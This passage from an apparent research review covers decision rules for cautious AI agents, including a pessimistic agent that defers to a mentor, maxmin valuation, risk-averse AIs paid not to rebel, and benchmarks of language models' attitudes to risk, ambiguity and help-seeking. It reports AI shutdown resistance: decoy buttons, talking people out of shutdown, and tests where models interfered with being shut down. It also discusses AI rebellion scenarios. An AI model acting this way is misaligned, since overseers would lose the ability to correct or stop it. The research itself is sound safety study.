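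In the earlier paper, Thornley raises a more basic objection to any trained aversion to resisting shutdown. The aversion might be too weak, so that a large enough opportunity would overcome it, or too narrow. An agent that has learned not to block the shutdown button could still make a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to interfere. Ranking obedience first fixes the weakness, provided the ranking holds, but the system still has to recognise every kind of disobedience. Nayebi's agent would have to learn its measures of deference, truthfulness and impact from data, and Nayebi accepts that the quality and coverage of those data are the main remaining problem.

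## What proposed cautious agents and present models do

Designers can't list in advance every way an AI might do harm or evade its overseers. They could instead build an agent that avoids causing anything that has never happened unless someone it trusts causes it first. Cohen and Hutter (2020) define such an agent, which uses a version of the maxmin rule, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

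### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It considers many world-models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward in the light of everything that has happened so far. It also has a mentor, who may be a human and can choose actions on its behalf. At each step, the agent:

1. updates the probability of every world-model by Bayes' rule;
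2. keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds β, a number below 1 that the designer picks;
3. finds the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of those models, and records that worst-case figure as Y;
4. draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out X, the expected reward if that mentor took over in that world;
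5. lets the mentor choose the action if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is zero, and otherwise follows its own policy.

With a higher β, the agent keeps more models and so is more pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and the chance that the agent consults the mentor falls to zero.

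Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened, such as the hospital system falsifying its log. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model. The number c comes from a rival model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. It is the rival's initial probability as a fraction of w. As long as E hasn't happened, the two models have made the same predictions, so no evidence can count against the rival. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the rival in its set, and any policy that would now cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or, if every policy is worth zero, asks the mentor.

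The designer never has to describe E, but β may have to be very close to 1. If the true model starts with a probability of 1% and the rival with 0.1%, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model. If it rose to 50%, a β of 0.9995 would be enough.

These results assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's real policy. They also assume that true rewards stay above some positive minimum and that a program can recognise E within set limits on time and memory. The performance results apply only in the long run and do not bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor. The agent could not be run with a realistic set of models, and Cohen and Hutter present it as a guide for designing practical approximations.

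The agent also doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

### Why the pessimist asks for help

Most of the agent's requests don't come from the worst-case rule. Cohen and Hutter added the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration, and X is a random draw from the agent's beliefs, not a worst case. Suppose the agent knows that the coin picked urn X in the two-urn example and that the mentor would bet. It thinks urn X is equally likely to hold no black marbles, five or ten. With a β of 0.95 it keeps all three possibilities, so its own policy is to decline the bet. With payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, declining is worth 0.25, and the mentor's bet is worth 0,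 0.5 or 1. If only the next reward counts and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent hands over the decision one time in six.

The zero condition does come from pessimism. Suppose a pharmacist gives the hospital system a kind of order that nobody has given before, so that obeying and ignoring it would both be unprecedented. If β is high enough for the agent to account for the risks of both, every policy has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent asks its mentor. Caution supports oversight here only because the designers specified what to do when every option looks equally bad.

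This agent also has no reason to refuse free information, because at each step it picks a whole policy as if it could commit to that policy. But at the next step it picks a new one, which it did not predict it would do. In the two-urn case, it will agree to hear the name of the urn while planning to bet, then decide not to bet once it hears the name, unless it happens to consult the mentor. If designers made it able to predict its own later choices, it would have a reason to pay to avoid hearing the name.

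### Too little exploration is not refusal

An agent that won't experiment can look like one that avoids information. Suppose the hospital system has to treat 100 patients with the same disease. The old drug cures half of them. The new one cures either everyone or no one, and the system treats both outcomes as possible. If it tries the new drug on the first patient, its worst case is 49.5 cures, compared with a sure 50 for the old drug, so a maxmin system never tries it, even if there are a million more patients to treat. An expected-utility maximiser that gave the new drug only a 10% chance of working would try it, because it would expect 54.55 cures.

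If someone offers the maxmin system the results of a finished trial for free, it has no reason to refuse them, because it can still guarantee 50 cures. It wouldn't pay for them, though. It avoids the experiment because getting information that way could leave a patient worse off.

The loss from not exploring can be large. In Grand-Clément's two-action example, not exploring lost the entire 4.29 that experimenting would have guaranteed. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

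A mentor helps by running the experiments the agent won't. But the performance theorem guarantees only that the agent will do as well as the mentor. If no pharmacist ever tries the new drug, the agent may never learn that it works.

### Histories that may end

Hutter later returned to worst-case choice through work on AIXI, an idealised agent he introduced in 2000. AIXI mixes the predictions of all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to simple ones. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions after a finite history, so the probabilities of the possible next steps add up to less than the probability of the history so far, leaving some probability unassigned.

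When an agent's probabilities add up to less than 1, researchers have sometimes interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue that it can just as naturally be interpreted as ignorance about what happens next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among continuations of the history. Wyeth and Hutter value policies with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1. In this setting, the integral equals the lowest expected utility over the set, so the agent follows the maxmin rule.

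If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the two interpretations give the same values, because the worst continuation gives zero reward forever and death also adds nothing to the reward the agent has already received. With other reward scales, the values can differ.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, half of the probability goes missing before the reward arrives, so the first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. If 1 is the lowest possible reward, an agent that treats missing probability as ignorance assumes it will still get at least 1 at every step.

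| What missing probability means | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| The history ends | 1 | 2/3 |
| The continuation is unknown, so assume the worst one | 1 | 4/3 |

An agent that interprets the missing probability as death plays safe, while the pessimistic agent takes the risk. With negative rewards, this reverses. Death then spares the first agent further losses, while the pessimistic agent expects the worst losses to continue. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work showing that agents of the first kind can become suicidal when rewards are negative. If the missing probability stood for a shutdown, the agent's attitude to the off switch would depend on the designer's scale of rewards and on how the agent interprets the missing probability.

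This agent keeps to its plans despite its pessimism. Wyeth and Hutter show that its values equal the expected utilities of an ordinary agent that gives each broken-off history the value of its worst continuation. A policy that is best at the start therefore stays best as observations arrive, so the agent has no reason to avoid free information to protect its plan. Wyeth and Hutter also warn that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One alternative is to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

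### Risk-averse AIs

A designer can make an AI cautious without making it ambiguity-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing utility for money and computing power. Forethought, a research organisation, wants such an AI to prefer a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Its main example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. However much the AI gains, its utility never rises above 1, so taking over the world is worth little more to it than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people have a 51% chance of paying what they promise if it cooperates. An offer of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate.

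This AI still maximises expected utility, so under the conditions of Good's theorem it has no reason to refuse free information, even about its chances of rebelling successfully. If it learned that its chances were 90%, a payment would keep it loyal only if it was at least 90% confident of receiving it.

Forethought's example uses exact probabilities. Replacing one of them with a range shows what ambiguity aversion would add. The table gives the payment needed to make the AI cooperate.

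| Chance of being paid | Chance that rebellion works | Using midpoints | Using maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50% | $394 | $394 |
| 40% to 90% | 50% | $147 | No payment is enough |
| 51% | 20% to 80% | $394 | $50 |

A maxmin AI would accept a smaller payment when it is unsure whether it could win, but no promised payment would persuade it if it were too unsure whether people would keep their word. This is a serious problem for the proposal. Forethought notes that developers control nearly everything an AI sees, which makes it hard for the AI to trust any offer. It recommends building a record of real payments, which would reduce the AI's uncertainty about being paid.

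Current models don't reliably have the risk attitude Forethought wants. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and varied the sure amount they could take instead. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral by their method. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than other leading models, and Opus 5.5 was so averse that it often refused. Every gamble had known odds, so these figures measure attitudes to risk, not ambiguity.

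Training can change these attitudes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training a model's general character can make it risk-averse even in situations unlike those in its training. The models were Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether their preferences are coherent enough for people to buy their cooperation.

### Language models at Ellsberg's urn

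*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 models on a choice between two urns. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 red and black balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing a red ball from either urn won the same prize, and the researchers varied its size.

Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people typically show. One version of Olmo 3 chose mostly by the order of the options, which made it seem neutral. Reasoning before answering brought models' choices closer to expected value when the odds were known, but Qwen3 still showed substantial ambiguity aversion when it reasoned.

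This is weaker evidence of ambiguity aversion than it looks, because the models had to pick one urn and both offered the same prize. An expected-utility maximiser with no reason to favour either colour would be indifferent between the urns, and could still choose the known one every time. A model that assigned a lower probability to drawing red from the unknown urn would also choose the known one. To rule out these explanations, an experimenter would have to offer a bet on black as well and make the unknown urn pay slightly more.

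The preference also shifted easily. When Tak and colleagues prompted a small Qwen3 model to act sad, it chose the known urn even more often, but when they induced sadness by changing its internal activations, it chose the known urn less often.

Older evidence comes from *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which put classic questions about preferences and beliefs to twelve models from four families, drawing on a literature that goes back to Ellsberg. On the six questions about preferences, more advanced or larger models gave more human-like and less rational answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four, Claude 3 Haiku on three and Claude 2 on one. These counts combine several kinds of preference, so they don't show how averse the models were to ambiguity. Telling a model to think like a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its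 answers modestly more rational.

### Do models take free information?

A model's preference for known odds doesn't show what it would do when offered information. *From Search to Decision* (2026) distinguishes between recognising uncertainty, deciding to look something up, and judging whether looking it up is worthwhile. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) comes closest to offering models free information. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios. In two of these, the gamble's chance of success was given only as a range, from 10% to 50%. Before choosing, a model could read up to two, three or four of seven information cards for free.

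The models read nearly every card they could. They opened an average of 2.00 cards when the limit was two, at least 2.98 when it was three and at least 3.98 when it was four. The 198 students who faced the same scenarios opened all four cards in only 54% of decisions about gains and 34% about losses. The cards also affected the models' choices. When the options mentioned losses, GPT-4.1 chose the safe one 38% of the time without cards and 96% with four.

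Chandramouli and Gernand were studying how wording affects choices, and their design didn't really let a model decline to open a card. If a model named no card, they asked it again, whereas students could choose without opening any cards. But only 18 of 8,639 runs with cards needed a second request of any kind, so outright refusal must have been rare. The theory doesn't predict refusal here anyway, because the models held no hedge that the cards could undo.

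### Asking for help when it can only lose

Some models ask for help even when doing so is sure to lower their score. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer for itself or consult an expert, whose accuracy was stated and whose answer then replaced the model's own. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but the model lost points for consulting the expert and for waiting.

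At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5, even if the expert answered correctly, while a model that answered for itself scored at least 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 consulted the expert more than half the time at this charge.

No decision rule discussed so far can explain this. Answering alone is better whatever the facts are, and therefore under every probability, so expected utility, maxmin, minimax regret and maximality all require it. All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but what they were told about the expert had little effect. With no charges, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the rate of requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall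 of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.

Because the expert's answer replaced the model's, this experiment measures something closer to deferring than to receiving information. The models' readiness to defer offers limited reassurance, because a model that hardly responds to an expert's accuracy would also defer to a bad overseer, and its willingness to defer may not survive training. You et al. fine-tuned three of the models to pay more attention to the scores. This cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions of the same kind, but made the models less consistent across situations where consulting was worth the same.

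In a separate task with eight models, they also had an external program compare the expected scores and choose between the model's answer and the expert's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than letting the models decide for themselves. Designers could similarly put a maxmin rule in a program that controls a language model, even though, as Neth concedes, nothing in the model itself obviously corresponds to such a rule. The combined system could then turn down free information even if the model inside it never would.

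None of these experiments tests whether a model would refuse free information because of ambiguity. Bradley and Steele's urns would test this directly. The experimenter could let a model choose whether to hear the name of the urn before betting, and sometimes charge a small fee for *not* hearing it. In a control, each urn would hold exactly five black marbles. A maxmin agent would pay to avoid the name in the original version but not in the control, while a model that skipped useless information would treat the two versions alike.

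In some tests, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. None of these tests links this behaviour to ambiguity, and a model that was only trying to finish its task might do the same even if it knew every probability.
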